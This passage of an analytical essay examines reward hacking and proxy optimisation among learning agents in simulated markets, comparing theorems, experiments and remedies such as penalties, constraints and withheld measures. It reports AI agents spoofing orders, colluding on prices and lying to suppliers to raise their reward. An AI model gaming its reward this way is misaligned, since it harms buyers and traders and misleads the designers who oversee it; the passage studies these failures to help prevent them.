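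The theorem proves that such a pair exists, but it doesn't show how to find λ or that a proxy the designer already has will work. The argument for catastrophe also relies on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except within groups of equally good outcomes. Markets have more structure than that, since someone who knows that customers dislike one hidden fee can guess that they'll dislike another. Vending-Bench also doesn't show misconduct rising steadily with capability, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average and never lied to suppliers. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns far more capable agents.

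### Several learners at once

These results all describe a single agent, and Neth lists strategic interaction among the things the model of omitted goods leaves out. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues extends most easily to several agents, because if the other agents' strategies stay fixed, each learner faces a single-agent problem in which an imperfect proxy can still mislead it. The difference reward avoids this because it ranks an agent's strategies exactly as the measured total does.

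Even this guarantee holds only when one agent changes at a time. In the earlier marketplace example, three of the eight sellers are inside, and a fourth entrant would raise total income from 31 to 32. If three sellers enter at once, each expecting to be the fourth, the total falls to 28.

The argument about omitted goods applies to whatever a single agent controls, but competition between agents can produce a good that no agent's reward includes. For example, buyers benefit when sellers undercut each other, and they lose that benefit when sellers collude.

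The stopping rule carries over least well to multi-agent simulations. As the other agents learn, the consequences of an agent's strategies change, and the geometric shape changes with them. The distance to the next side, and even the angle between the two rewards, can be different a thousand steps later. The AI Economist's tax planner had this problem early in training, when its reward partly reflected how badly untrained workers acted, so stopping then could have preserved a bad tax.

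Limiting capability creates a different problem, because a restrained agent may lose to unrestrained ones. Competition can push a whole population towards its proxy even if no agent learns. Suppose each shop on a platform has 10 hours a week. An hour spent on the product adds 1 to its quality and 1 to the shop's rating, while an hour spent polishing the description adds 2 to the rating and nothing to quality. A shop that polishes for two hours has a quality of 8 and a rating of 12, while one that polishes for six has a quality of 4 and a rating of 16. If the lowest-rated shop closes every month and a copy of the highest-rated one replaces it, average ratings rise while average quality falls.

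The drift may stop before quality disappears. Agent-based modelling suggests that this kind of competition settles at a level of corruption that depends on how much information the proxy contains about the goal and how much weight the competitors give to the goal itself. Q-learning programs give weight only to their reward, so only the quality of the proxy can limit the corruption. Language models may give the goal some weight because of earlier training, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to when it gave ethical reasons for refusing to collude. But if refusing costs money, a market in which only the highest earners survive will gradually lose the models that refuse.

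### Failures that the reward did not cause

Some of the bad outcomes had little to do with the reward. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) criticise the common assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its stated objective. They argue that it doesn't, because the model may be unable to represent the best strategy, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best solution available.

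The pricing experiments contain examples of the last two. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, programs that had learned from one partner did much worse with a new one. In Asker and colleagues' experiments, changing only the learning method raised prices far above cost.

One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to ask whether an agent that earned more of the same reward would behave better or worse. A Gemini seller stuck at a price of 3.00 could have earned far more by cutting it, which would also have helped buyers, so it failed at learning or reasoning. Byrd's unrestricted agent earned over a hundred times as much as the honest strategy, so a better optimiser would have had a strong incentive to spoof, and only a change to the reward or the available actions could help.

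Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Such a limit would have been the wrong remedy for the Gemini sellers, at least in the short run, because buyers were suffering from too little optimisation.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that maximising a proxy tends to turn out badly, but disputes the condition under which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove it. The condition is too weak in one respect, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted good can fall low enough. In the two-good example, an agent that starts with 2 of each ends up with a total of 4.25, slightly better than the 4 it started with. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, such as one measured from 0 to 1.

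Neth proposes a simpler condition, which holds when some good omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today and every feasible situation in which that good is at its minimum is worse than today. The condition holds for an agent that starts with 3 of each good but not for one that starts with 2. Under it, designers have to compare the result of optimisation with what they have now as well as with the ideal. A flawed proxy can still improve on the one it replaces. For example, the seller rewarded for units sold produced gains from trade of 30, which is 2 below the best possible but 6 above what a lone seller produced when rewarded for profit.

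These results also concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. In a market with several learners, a designer who sees performance on the goal getting worse may not know whether the proxy or another agent is causing the decline.

### Remedies compared

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, attributes reward hacking to three forces. A reward compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, optimisation drives the model towards whatever the score misses, and the model and its evaluator adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. The survey is about large language and multimodal models, but these three forces also help compare remedies in simulated markets, since each remedy acts mainly on one of them.

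| Remedy | Best evidence in the cases | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Added penalty | Byrd's recogniser cut other traders' losses by almost 90 per cent | Losses about 50 times as large as with honest trading |
| Constraint on actions | No spoofing when Byrd's agent could not cancel orders | A market maker needs to cancel orders |
| Composite score | Firms' survival in Agent Bazaar's price-war market rose from 21 to 87 per cent | The score can rank an expensive market above a cheap one |
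| Human votes | Koster and colleagues' planner won more votes from new players than rules designed by researchers | A majority can override a minority |
| Measure withheld from training | Real engagement exposed a misleading 70.7 per cent win rate in *CharacterFlywheel* | It detects a problem but does not correct it |

Penalties work best when the designer can calculate the harm. The difference reward, for example, is in effect an exact penalty for crowding. Spooner and colleagues' asymmetric damping also acted on a quantity known exactly in the simulation, and it made profits steadier for all ten shares. When a neural network has to estimate the harm, the agent can gain reward by causing harm that the network misses.

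A penalty also fails to deter bad behaviour that gains an agent more than the penalty takes away. Constraints block harmful actions however profitable they are, so they are the most reliable remedy where a designer can separate those actions from legitimate ones. An instruction in a prompt does not block actions in this way, and in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues it did not reduce collusion.

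Composite scores reduce compression, but how much depends on their weights. Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that an agent with limited resources will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. In their model, the agent partly shares the designer's goal, so it doesn't always abandon these qualities entirely. Suppose it has 10 hours to divide between two equally important qualities, each of which grows with the square root of the time spent on it. The best division is 5 hours each. If half of the agent's motivation comes from the designer's goal and half from an evaluation that covers only the first quality, with a weight of 1, it spends 8 hours on the first and 2 on the second. Adding the second quality to the evaluation at a weight of 0.2 raises its time to only 2.6 hours, and it gets the full 5 hours only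 when the weights are equal.

Wang and Huang also claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the evaluation weights it below its true importance, but their own formulas contradict this. If the second quality is unmeasured and the first has a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the first still gets 7.8 hours, far more than its ideal 5. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on its weight relative to the other qualities, so a designer can't check the terms of a composite score one at a time.

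Votes are the reward best supported by evidence from people, since Koster and colleagues tested their planner on new players. But El and Zou's simulated readers also voted, in a sense, and they rewarded invented claims. The results may differ because the players in the sharing game had played under both rules and seen how many coins they received, while the readers chose between two pitches without seeing the product. Votes are probably a better reward when people cast them after experiencing the consequences, though they still exclude anyone who is affected but has no vote.

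Measures kept out of the reward are valuable because agents tend to neglect what they aren't rewarded for. Such measures are easy to compute in a simulation, because the modeller sets how much buyers value the goods and can calculate their gains exactly. Agent Bazaar could have reported buyers' gains in its price-war market without training on them. Because the buyers are invented, the figures would be stronger evidence of a problem in the simulation than of the absence of one in a real market.

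A designer can also use a withheld measure to decide when to stop optimising. Neth discusses a strategy of optimising a proxy until the true outcome starts to get worse, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. The designer needs to know only whether the outcome is improving, not by how much, and doesn't need to estimate the angle that Karwowski and colleagues' rule depends on. The strategy fails if the harm appears late, as it would if a shop's misled customers returned their purchases a month after the sale.

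Designers also have to keep the measure out of every decision that shapes the agents, including decisions made after training. A designer who trains twenty agents and keeps the one with the best score on the withheld measure has begun to optimise that measure, and will need a new one to judge that agent.
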